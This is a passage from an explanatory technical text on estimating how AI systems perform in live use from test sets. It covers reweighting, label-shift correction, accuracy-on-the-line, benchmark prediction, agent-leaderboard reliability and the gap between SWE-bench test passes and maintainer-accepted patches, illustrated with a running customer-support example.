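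Label shift calls for a different calculation, in which the weights belong to the correct answers: $P(y)/Q(y)$. The engineers can't see the correct answers for live tickets, but they can infer the mix from what the system does. In the test, the charge filter flagged 60% of the tickets that needed a human and 20% of those that didn't. If a share $p$ of live tickets need a human and customers of each sort write as before, the filter will flag $0.60p + 0.20(1-p)$ of live tickets. It actually flags 52%, so

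$$p = \frac{0.52 - 0.20}{0.60 - 0.20} = 0.80.$$

Half of the test tickets needed a human, so the weights are 1.6 for those tickets and 0.4 for the others, and the weighted accuracy is again 64%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* uses the same equation, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, to adjust a language model's count of rule-breaking content for the model's errors. If the filter flagged tickets that need a human and tickets that don't at nearly the same rate, the equation's denominator would be close to zero and the estimate would be useless.

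Which assumption is plausible depends on how the data were produced. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers the case where a language model grades answers and evaluators measure its errors on a separate set built for that purpose. The real test may contain a different share of wrong answers. The judge's chance of passing a wrong answer can still be the same on both sets, but the chance that a passed answer is wrong generally changes, because it depends on the share of wrong answers in the set.

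### Tickets that the test set lacks

Suppose a tenth of live tickets concern gift cards, which the company introduced after collecting the test set, and the rest divide equally between simple tickets and disputes. Reweighting can't correct for this, because the test set has no gift-card tickets to weight. Statisticians call this a failure of *overlap* or *support*. The engineers can still calculate limits on the live success rate. The other tickets contribute $0.9 \times 0.775$, or about 69.8 percentage points, and gift cards add between 0 and 10, so the rate lies between 69.8% and 79.8%. Even if it resolved every gift-card ticket, the assistant would fall short of the contracted rate. If the limits had been 80% and 90%, the engineers would have had to test gift-card tickets before deciding.

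Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, classified the messages in 4,782 real sessions from JetBrains programming tools and looked closely at the sessions with at least three user messages. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro but well under half of the messages in those sessions. Reweighting could correct the balance between features and fixes, but it can't add missing kinds of request. For example, 6.1% of the messages ask the agent to explain how the project's code works, and benchmarks of this type have no such requests. Slinko and colleagues therefore generated new questions and placed them among the existing tasks. They also found that three public collections of coding sessions differed from the JetBrains sessions and from one another, so a benchmark that matches one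 product's users may not match another's.

A kind of input that is very rare in the test is nearly as much of a problem as one that is missing. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real requests to coding agents with 1,229 problems from two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests in public code projects. Bare requests, which state the problem and add little else, made up 88% of the real requests and 7% of the benchmark. Weighting the benchmark to match the real mix would give each bare problem a weight of about 12.6 and leave an effective sample of only about 110 problems. The bare problems may also involve different work from the detailed ones, in which case their success rate would reflect that difference as well as the missing detail.

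Kim and colleagues instead took 381 of the problems and removed information from their descriptions until the mix matched the real requests, but kept the required code changes the same. Seven language models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer problems on average than with the original descriptions, and one model, MiMo V2.5 Pro, moved from fourth place to second. Because the comparison used the same problems with both sets of descriptions, missing detail and casual wording probably caused the drop. The study counted a problem as solved if the code passed the benchmark's own tests, and didn't measure whether real developers would have been satisfied.

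### Shifts that the weights miss

In the original example with two kinds of ticket, the assistant might resolve only 45% of live billing disputes, instead of the 60% it resolved in the test. Its contract performance would then be $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.45 = 70\%$. The weighted estimate would still be 77.5%, with the same confidence interval, because only the frequencies come from live data.

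A finer description of the tickets might reveal the cause. Perhaps the assistant resolves 75% of first-time disputes and 30% of repeated ones, and repeated disputes make up a third of the disputes in the test but two thirds in live use. It would then resolve 60% of disputes in the test and 45% in live use. In that case, the difference looks like concept shift when the engineers record only "billing dispute", but it is covariate shift once they also record earlier contacts. Weights of 1.25 for first-time disputes and 5 for repeated ones then give the correct 70%. But if the cause is a new refund rule, dividing the old tickets more finely will not help.

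Unmarked live tickets show how often each recorded kind occurs, which kinds the test lacks, and how often the assistant gives each sort of answer. They can sometimes rule out label shift. For example, if the charge filter flagged 70% of live tickets, no value of $p$ would fit, because the filter flagged at most 60% of either group in the test. But they can't rule out covariate shift, because that assumption concerns success rates in live use, which nobody has observed. The same tickets are compatible with an assistant that resolves 60%, 45% or none of the live disputes. If experts marked 100 random live disputes, they would probably notice a fall to 45%, since a 15-point difference from the test is about two and a half standard errors.

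A test set can also be biased by how cases enter it. Kawano and colleagues note that live conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint or a flag. They simulated this kind of selection with PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language models' responses, by giving responses that users had rejected about twice the usual chance of being sampled. This biased the average rating. A larger sample did not remove the bias, and the 95% intervals missed the true value far more than 5% of the time. They point out that the labelled data alone can't show whether a correction for such selection is right.

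A *doubly robust* estimate gives some protection against bad weights. It adds a model $\mu(x)$ that predicts success from the features of a ticket. With $m$ live tickets and $n$ test tickets,

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in \text{live}} \mu(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{test}} w(x_i)\,\big(s_i - \mu(x_i)\big).$$

The first term averages the model's predictions over live tickets, and the second corrects that average using the model's weighted errors on the test. Suppose the weights are right but $\mu$ is crude and predicts 88% for every ticket. The first term is then 88% and the second is $-10.5$ points, which gives 77.5%. If $\mu$ correctly predicts 95% and 60% but every weight is wrongly set to 1, the first term is already 77.5% and the second is zero. The estimate is wrong only if both the model and the weights are wrong. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* tested an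 estimator of this kind on partly simulated ratings with known true values, and its confidence intervals stayed valid under more sampling bias than those of methods that ignore such bias. The method assumes no concept shift. In the example with 45%, the model and the weights both rely on the test's 60%, so the doubly robust estimate is also 77.5%.

### Bounds on a hidden shift

If the engineers can't measure a hidden shift, they may still be able to put a bound on its size. Suppose they assume that the live success rate on each kind of ticket is within five points of the test rate. The overall live rate is then between 72.5% and 82.5%, which is below the 85% the contract requires. Even if the assistant resolved every simple live ticket, it would have to resolve 70% of live disputes to reach 85%, ten points more than in the test.

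Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, give a bound for cases where some hidden feature, such as the number of earlier contacts, affects both success and how often a ticket occurs. If $\theta_w$ is the weighted estimate without that feature,

$$|\theta_w - \theta| \le \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu.$$

An evaluator can calculate two of these quantities from the data. $\sigma^2$ is the variation in success that the recorded features leave unexplained, here 0.086, and $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight, here 1.5625, or 1,000 divided by the effective sample size of 640. The evaluator has to assume the other three. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the unexplained variation that the hidden feature would explain, $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which it would increase the average squared weight, and $\rho$ is the strength of the correlation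 between its effects on success and on the weights. In the example of repeated disputes, $C_Y^2$ is about 0.105, $C_D^2$ is 0.4 and $\rho$ is 1. The bound is then 7.5 points, which is exactly the difference between 77.5% and 70%. An evaluator who doesn't know these values can leave out an available feature, see how much difference it makes, and assume that the hidden features are about as strong, which is a judgement that other people can inspect.

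### Weighted benchmarks checked against a target

Lin and colleagues also tried the correction on GPT-4.1. They started from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that the model had probably seen in training, and used a doubly robust estimate to predict the model's performance on two altered versions. One version changes surface details such as numbers, while the other changes the reasoning a problem requires. Both predictions were higher than the model's actual performance, and the error was larger where the reasoning had changed.

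The features seem to be the reason. With most of the language tools that Lin and colleagues used to compare the problems, MATH and the version with altered reasoning overlapped almost completely, so the average squared weight was close to 1. An effective sample size close to the full one can therefore mean that the two sets are alike, or that the features miss what separates them. The worst-case bound reached the model's true performance once they assumed strong enough hidden features. But they used the true performance to find that point, so the experiment measured the hidden shift rather than predicting it. The target was also another benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how large hidden shifts are in ordinary use.

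A comparison between code projects also suggests, weakly, that familiar test material can inflate scores in a way that reweighting would miss. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), the best combination of agent and model resolved 22.96% of issues from the projects that SWE-bench uses and 18.89% of issues from other projects, although the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. If simpler projects are easier, weighting by size would have predicted a higher score on the other projects. Training on the better-known projects could explain the gap, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

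Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, had more success with weights learned from model rankings instead of frequencies. They learned a weight for each of about 21,000 benchmark questions so that the weighted scores of smaller models reproduced a target ranking, then used those weights to rank models with at least 70 billion parameters. The rank correlation with a target for helpfulness rose from 0.15 without weighting to 0.71, compared with 0.49 for the best single task in the benchmark. This is good evidence that a benchmark can contain useful information that is lost in its plain average. But the target rankings came from reward models, not users, and reward models are trained to predict the preferences of people or other models. The learned weights also predict only how models rank, not how often they succeed. The method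 needed target rankings for around 1,000 models, although Gutierrez and colleagues found with hindsight that 20 well-chosen ones could have been enough. With another reward model, whose ranking had almost no relation to the unweighted benchmark, the correlation rose only from 0.04 to 0.33.

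## What correlations across many models show

The support company had only eight earlier assistants to learn from. Researchers who study image classifiers and language models can often score hundreds of systems on two datasets, fit a relation between the two scores, and use it to forecast a new system's second score from its first. Suppose the company had twenty earlier assistants whose live success rates, in percentage points, lay close to the line

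$$\text{live} = 1.2 \times \text{test} - 21.$$

The forecast for an assistant that scores 88% on the test is then 84.6%. If the earlier assistants' live rates scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the new assistant has about a 40% chance of reaching the 85% in its contract. Both figures assume the new assistant follows the same line as the old ones.

### A second test set for image classifiers

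ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure behind its test set to make a new one with 10,000 images. They took photos from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and had paid online workers pick out the valid ones under the original instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, by about 10 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The model that had been first, with 82.9%, came third with 72.2%, and the one that had been fourth came first, also with 72.2%. The new scores lay close to a line:

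$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2.$$

Chance can't explain the drop, because the random error with 10,000 images is at most about one point. Recht and colleagues also found little sign that years of tuning against the old test images had made models good at those particular images. Later models would have gained more from such tuning, so their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on the new images, but it grew slightly. The researchers concluded that the new images were a little harder, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their pool of candidates. A seemingly minor choice about which images to keep can therefore change every model's score by ten points while leaving the ranking almost unchanged.

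The ranking of methods can stay the same under a much larger change of data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* discusses an experiment by Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt with ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different in content. They trained six well-known image-classification algorithms on it. Absolute accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet, but the algorithms ranked in the same order, with similar gains from one to the next. This supports the claim that ImageNet identified better algorithms, but not reusing an ImageNet-trained classifier for another purpose, since Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every algorithm on the new data.

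### A straight line on a stretched scale

A straight line in percentages can't hold everywhere. The ImageNet formula gives a model with 15% accuracy on the old test a negative score on the new one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, therefore put both accuracies on the *probit* scale, which replaces a share $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area to its left. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so differences near 0% and 100% count for more. The relation is then

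$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}).$$

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) estimated $a = -0.309$ and $b = 0.946$ for the two ImageNet test sets. With these values, a model that scores 80% on the old test should score 68.7% on the new one, which agrees with the formula in percentages. For a model that scores 95% on the old test, these values give 89.4% and the formula in percentages gives 85.3%, so the choice of scale matters for models much better than those used to fit the line.

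Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and scored them on many pairs of datasets. They fitted a line to the scores for each pair and measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for. It was 0.996 for 219 models on the two ImageNet test sets. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images, even though these models were trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and the new test used pictures from 2016 to 2018. The new test also scored each model only on the region of the world where it did worst. When the researchers compared CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, with a re-created version, half-trained networks, networks trained on a fraction of the data, and much older methods all fell on the same line as the best networks. This is further evidence that tuning did not cause the drops, since nobody had spent years adjusting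 half-trained networks to the old test.

The result was very different for images of breast-cancer tissue. The models were trained on slides from several hospitals and tested on slides from another, which differed mainly in staining and imaging. Among models that correctly classified 95% of new images from the original hospitals, accuracy at the other hospital ranged from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. A high score on slides from the original hospitals therefore didn't show whether a model would work at the other one.

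### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Baek and colleagues found that, for many image datasets, evaluators can tell whether their models fall on a line from how often pairs of models give the same answer. Counting these agreements doesn't require correct answers for the new data. This is useful because evaluators who had correct answers could measure accuracy directly.

Suppose the company has several neural networks that decide whether a refund request is valid, a labelled test set, and many unlabelled live requests.

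1. For each pair of networks, the engineers count how often the two agree on test requests and how often they agree on live ones. One pair agrees on 90% of test requests and 80% of live ones, and another on 80% and 70%.
2. They convert these shares to the probit scale and fit a line. With these two pairs, the slope is 0.72 and the intercept is −0.08. In practice they would use many pairs and check that the points lie close to the line.
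3. They assume that accuracy follows the same line as agreement.
4. They enter a network's test accuracy. For 85%, the line gives a live accuracy of about 75%.

The third step is surprising, because two networks can agree by making the same mistake. But the slopes and intercepts for accuracy and agreement were close on most datasets where the accuracies lay on a line, as Baek and colleagues' results show:

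| New data | $R^2$ for accuracy | $R^2$ for agreement | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-created ImageNet test | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| Re-created CIFAR-10 test (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.768 | 0.839 |
| Later satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| Animal photos from new cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.700 | 0.411 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.373 | 0.381 |

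For a model that scores 80% on the old ImageNet test, the agreement line predicts 70.7% on the new one, two percentage points higher than the accuracy line does. On datasets where the agreement points lay on a line, the average prediction error was two points or less. Where the accuracies scattered, as with the tissue images, the agreement points scattered too, so researchers could detect the problem without knowing the correct answers.

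Agreement still can't fully replace correct answers. If the company shortens its refund period and every network keeps applying the old rule, the networks will agree with one another as much as before, and the estimate won't reflect the fall in accuracy. The method also failed for older kinds of classifier, whose agreement often followed a line, but not the same line as their accuracy. Baek and colleagues had no theory to explain why neural networks were different. Agreement is also harder to measure for support replies, because two replies can be equally correct without matching word for word.

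### When a better test score goes with worse results

The tissue models' test scores were a poor guide to their performance at the other hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a worse case, in which models with higher test scores did worse on new data. The researchers used satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the label, so a model could partly guess the label from the region, and they added label noise with a probability of 0.5. They trained more than 400 models and tested them on images without the artificial correlation. The negative correlation between original and new accuracy appeared among models that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The correlation was positive among models trained without the wrong labels, and weaker but still positive among models that had seen the wrong labels but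 hadn't fitted all of them.

To fit a wrong label, a model has to rely on something other than the real subject of the image, such as *nuisance features*, which are details irrelevant to the task. These do little harm while they vary as they did in training, but if they all change in an unfavourable direction, their effects add up. Suppose a classifier is right when its total score is above zero, the real subject contributes 1, and each nuisance feature has a weight of 0.1. If each nuisance feature is 0.5 lower on average in the new data, a classifier that uses 10 of them loses 0.5 and is still right, while one that uses 30 loses 1.5 and is wrong.

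Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. Let $k$ be the number of nuisance features in use, $\tau$ and $M$ the smallest and largest weights on them, $\gamma$ the average push of the shift against those weights, $C$ the highest score that the classifier gives to any example, and $\sigma$ the random variation in the shift. When the shift is large enough compared with the scores ($C \le \tau\gamma k$), an example that the classifier got right becomes wrong with a probability of at least

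$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}.$$

With 30 nuisance features and $\sigma = 0.3$, as above, this probability is about 99%. It rises with $k$, which explains how the correlation can reverse. In simulations with noisy labels, training on more data improved accuracy on the original distribution because the classifier learned the real signal better. But the extra data also gave the classifier more wrong labels to memorise, so it used more nuisance features and did worse after the shift.

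The noise in the satellite experiment was extreme, and Sanyal and colleagues found that the reversal in their image datasets occurred only with both the misleading correlation and the noisy labels. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often correlations reverse in practice. The company would have more reason to worry if it had trained its assistants to reproduce old staff decisions exactly and many of those decisions were wrong.

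### Predicting one language benchmark from others

Language model developers now publish scores on dozens of benchmarks, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested how many of these scores can be predicted from the rest. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the possible combinations. Their method predicts a missing score from the model's general level, the benchmark's general difficulty and a small correction for how the two match. After converting scores to a scale similar to the probit scale, they model the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

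$$\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_b + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_b$ are the offsets for the model and the benchmark, and the last two terms describe how the model's strengths fit the skills the benchmark requires. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the other half, with a median error of 4.6 points.

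They also simulated the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, they used only results from models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random and predicted the others. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But they counted each revealed score as a prediction with no error, so part of this improvement is automatic. For a model with 25 known scores, revealing ten sets 40% of the errors to zero. The 4.6-point error from the earlier experiment is a better guide to the error on a benchmark that nobody has run.

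Predictions with this much error can help a developer decide which benchmarks to run, but they are too inaccurate for the support company, which can accept a drop of at most three points from the test to live use. The study also predicted only benchmark scores, so it provides no direct evidence about how an assistant performs with customers.

### What general ability explains

These predictions work largely because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with a single measure of general capability. Stronger models also tend to be better at support work, so the company might find that a mathematics benchmark predicts how its assistants rank in live use. That wouldn't show that the benchmark measures anything specific to support, or that it could distinguish between two equally capable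 models when only one follows the refund rules.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether specialised benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They scored 23 open-weight models from six families on four benchmarks of commonsense reasoning and on eight applied tasks that seem to need it, such as identifying a character's false belief or recognising sarcasm. Some correlations between benchmarks and tasks were high. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what an ambiguous word refers to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task. Other correlations were weak or negative.

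They then calculated partial correlations, removing from both scores whatever model size, model family and results on unrelated benchmarks can predict, and correlating what is left. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none was statistically significant. The study could easily have missed a moderate relation, because it had only 23 models and several controls, and some applied tasks were small, one with only 31 items. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that commonsense benchmarks measure a separate ability, but it doesn't refute it either.

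The results were more favourable when Gevers and Daelemans fitted a prediction on five model families and applied it to the sixth. For the task about false beliefs, size and unrelated benchmarks alone predicted accuracy worse than guessing the average ($R^2 = -0.28$), and adding the commonsense scores raised $R^2$ to 0.48. For a task about the physical plausibility of stories, adding them raised $R^2$ from 0.04 to 0.45. Predictions of sarcasm recognition were worse than guessing the average in every version. The study also included cleaned or reworded versions of all four benchmarks, but they were no better overall at predicting the applied tasks. The reworded WinoGrande was much worse than the original at predicting performance on the false-belief task, with a correlation of 0.35.

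Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar tension in "economic" benchmarks, which are meant to stand in for paid professional work. Zhu studied a leaderboard with eight academic benchmarks and four economic ones, two of which come from a family of tests for customer-service agents. Only 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve, and Zhu asked two questions about them.

The *structural* question was whether the economic benchmarks vary together in a way that a general factor doesn't explain. Zhu used a standard rule that keeps an extra factor only if it accounts for more variation than a factor from random data of the same size would. This left one general factor and no economic one. The *predictive* question was whether several factors forecast a hidden economic benchmark better than one general index does. The average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of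 the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would suggest. The average squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1.

The two answers are compatible. With so few configurations, a group of benchmarks needs a lot of shared variation of its own to count as a factor, but even a little can improve a forecast. The extra factors also helped to predict the eight other benchmarks, so they aren't evidence of a separate economic ability. The advantage reversed with forecasting methods based on decision trees, which fitted the economic scores less well.

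Zhu also found that release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate highly largely because newer models beat older ones on both. That trend does little to help a company choose between two models released in the same month.

A general average can also leave out information that matters for a particular use. Gutierrez and colleagues used smaller models to learn how much weight to give each question. On large models, the weighted scores ranked 78% of pairs in the same order as the helpfulness target, compared with 54% for the plain average.

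### Ranking models and ranking agents

An AI agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) asked how well agent leaderboards rank complete agents, each with a fixed scaffold, and how well they rank the underlying models regardless of scaffold. Their main data covered almost 30,000 task attempts on nine benchmarks by 54 models in 13 scaffolds.

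*Reliability* here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked, where 1 is perfect. Complete agents had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994. For the underlying models, the values ran from 0.148 to 0.841. The difference comes from models that do well in one scaffold and badly in another. With $T$ tasks and $S$ scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

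$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{task}}}{T} + \dfrac{V_{\text{scaffold}}}{S} + \dfrac{V_{\text{noise}}}{TS}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance of the lasting differences between models. $V_{\text{task}}$ and $V_{\text{scaffold}}$ are the variances that arise because some tasks and some scaffolds suit some models better than others, and $V_{\text{noise}}$ is the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks the task and noise terms in the denominator but not the scaffold term. If $V_{\text{model}}$ and $V_{\text{scaffold}}$ are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed $1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67$, however many tasks it has. Hardy and colleagues estimated that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of one web-browsing benchmark only from 0.148 to 0.153.

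The support company is in the harder position if it picks a model from a leaderboard and then runs it in its own software, because the leaderboard may reliably rank the agents it tested, but the company's agent isn't one of them. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Their estimates of model ability also put about 89% of model pairs in the same order as four benchmarks outside the leaderboard did, compared with about 73% for a plain average of scores. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models.

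### Choosing among the best

A correlation depends on how much the models differ, as well as on how accurate the test is. Suppose each assistant's live rate equals its test score minus a constant, plus a random deviation with a standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of two points. If the test scores have standard deviation $\sigma_x$, the correlation between test and live scores is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}}.$$

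For a mixed group of old and new assistants whose test scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_x = 12$ points, the correlation between test scores and live performance is 0.99. For a shortlist of the best ones, with $\sigma_x = 1$, it is 0.45, although the test is just as accurate. An assistant that scores ten points higher than another is almost certainly better in live use, but one that scores one point higher is better only about 64% of the time. Companies usually choose from a shortlist, so a correlation from a wide range of models overstates how much the test will help them.

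Zeng and Papailiopoulos's rankings show the same pattern. Their completed tables ordered 92.1% of model pairs correctly when the true scores differed by at least five points, but 83.8% when closer pairs were included. These figures are medians across benchmarks. If they held for all pairs pooled together, the tables would correctly order only about 56% of pairs less than five points apart, little better than chance.

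Gevers and Daelemans compared the top three models on each commonsense benchmark with the top three on each applied task. On average, the two lists shared about one model or fewer. A model's rank differed by six places on average between a benchmark and a task. With 23 models, the average difference between two random rankings would be about 7.7 places.

Patel reports on a contest for industrial AI agents in which 149 teams took part. The organisers ranked some entries on both a public test and a hidden one. For 20 planning entries, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.69, and hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower. These entries shared only eight distinct public scores, so the public test couldn't separate many of them. For 13 execution entries, the correlation was −0.13, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. That interval is too wide to show that the public ranking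 was useless, but it rules out a close match between the rankings.

### A new kind of model

A line that closely fits every earlier model may not fit the next one, and the closeness of the fit doesn't show whether it will. Miller and colleagues found this with wildlife photos from automatic cameras, where the new test used cameras in other places. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line, and models trained only on the wildlife photos followed another. Predictions for the first group from a line fitted to the second would have been systematically wrong. Yet on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the same line as the others.

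The same problem can arise when the new models are much larger. When Gutierrez and colleagues learned their question weights only from the smallest language models, most with fewer than a billion parameters, the weights ranked models of 30 billion parameters or more no better than chance. Including models of one to seven billion parameters improved the rankings, and adding larger ones made little further difference. A relation can therefore carry over to models several times larger, unless it was learned from models too weak to do the tasks at all.

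The support company would face this question if its earlier assistants had only answered from a help page and the new one could also issue refunds. The new assistant might score 88% on the old tickets and still make a kind of mistake in live use that the earlier ones could not. To check the forecast of 84.6%, the company could have experts mark 100 random live tickets. With a standard error of about 3.6 points, it would probably detect a ten-point shortfall but not a two-point one.

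## When the task itself is replaced

Reweighting a test changes how much each ticket counts, but the assistant still has to do the same thing to pass. Suppose the support company's test asks for one reply per ticket, and experts pass the reply if everything in it is true. In live use, a customer who is owed a refund also needs the assistant to issue it. An assistant that explains the refund rules correctly but never issues a refund could pass on all 1,000 tickets, and it would then score 100% under any weighting.

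Let $p$ be the share of tickets on which the assistant passes the test. Let $c$ be the share of those passes that also meet the contract, and $d$ the share of test failures that meet the contract anyway. If the test tickets already match the live mix, contract performance is

$$\theta = p\,c + (1-p)\,d.$$

The test measures only $p$. To learn $c$ and $d$, someone has to check what the test doesn't.

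A surrogate task can have two faults. It can leave out part of what the target demands, such as issuing the refund, which makes $c$ less than 1 and the score too high. It can also reward something that the target doesn't, such as following a standard template, so that good replies worded differently fail and $d$ is above 0. The errors from these two faults can cancel out in the score. If an assistant passes 80% of tickets, and 95% of the passes and 20% of the failures meet the contract, it also meets the contract on 80% of tickets. But a new version that differs only in having learned the template would score higher on the test and be no better for customers. Stoianov and colleagues' comparison with operators' templates seems to have had this second fault, since the version that scored better on it closed fewer live conversations.

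### Patches that pass tests and patches that maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench issues that people screened for faulty tests. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Automatic tests then check the patch. Those that failed before the original fix should now pass, and those that passed before should still pass. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the project's code.

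In March 2026 Whitfill, Wu and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a comparison of the two standards. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for their own projects: scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of the patches had passed the automatic tests. METR also included 31 that had failed, to check whether the tests reject good work. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

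METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the patches, but not where any particular patch came from. This blinding was imperfect, because AI-written code can have a recognisable style and a maintainer might remember an old patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a normalised score of 50%. This assumes that maintainers reject the same share of good patches whoever wrote them.

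Acceptance rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below the test scores, or 24.2 points after normalisation. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after normalisation. METR calculated its error bars as if the 68% were exact, but with only 47 patches the true rate could be between about 55% and 81%, which would make the normalised gap roughly 16 to 30 points. If the maintainers recognised some of the human patches and judged them more leniently, the gap is nearer the lower end. It is large in either case, and METR found it in all three projects.

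Maintainers' fussiness about final details doesn't seem to explain the gap. They also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

Some of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or broke the project's conventions, which the tests don't check. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue, which the tests are supposed to detect but sometimes missed. More tests might catch the second group but not the first. The mix of reasons also differed between models. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

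Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and leaks of the benchmark's problems into training data as reasons for abandoning it. OpenAI explains elsewhere that tests from real projects can be too strict, because their writers wanted to check one particular fix rather than any valid solution. METR's main analysis assumes that tests never reject valid work, so that $d = 0$. The 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and maintainers found wrongly rejected work on only one of those issues. METR hadn't chosen the patches at random, but correcting for the error rate they suggest made little difference.

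METR is much less sure about the trend. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), so chance could explain the difference. The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best at their release, and it reversed in scikit-learn. The study is good evidence that the tests overstated how much mergeable code these models wrote, but weak evidence that the overstatement was growing.

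METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The issues were old, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally run. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. Hong's tasks are not software issues, so the result doesn't update METR's 24 points, but it does show that models with high benchmark scores can still produce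 unacceptable work.

A maintainer's approval is also a surrogate when the real target is code that keeps working. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10% of the human changes needed one, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of work people give to agents, since the work was not assigned at random.

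### From finished patches to working time

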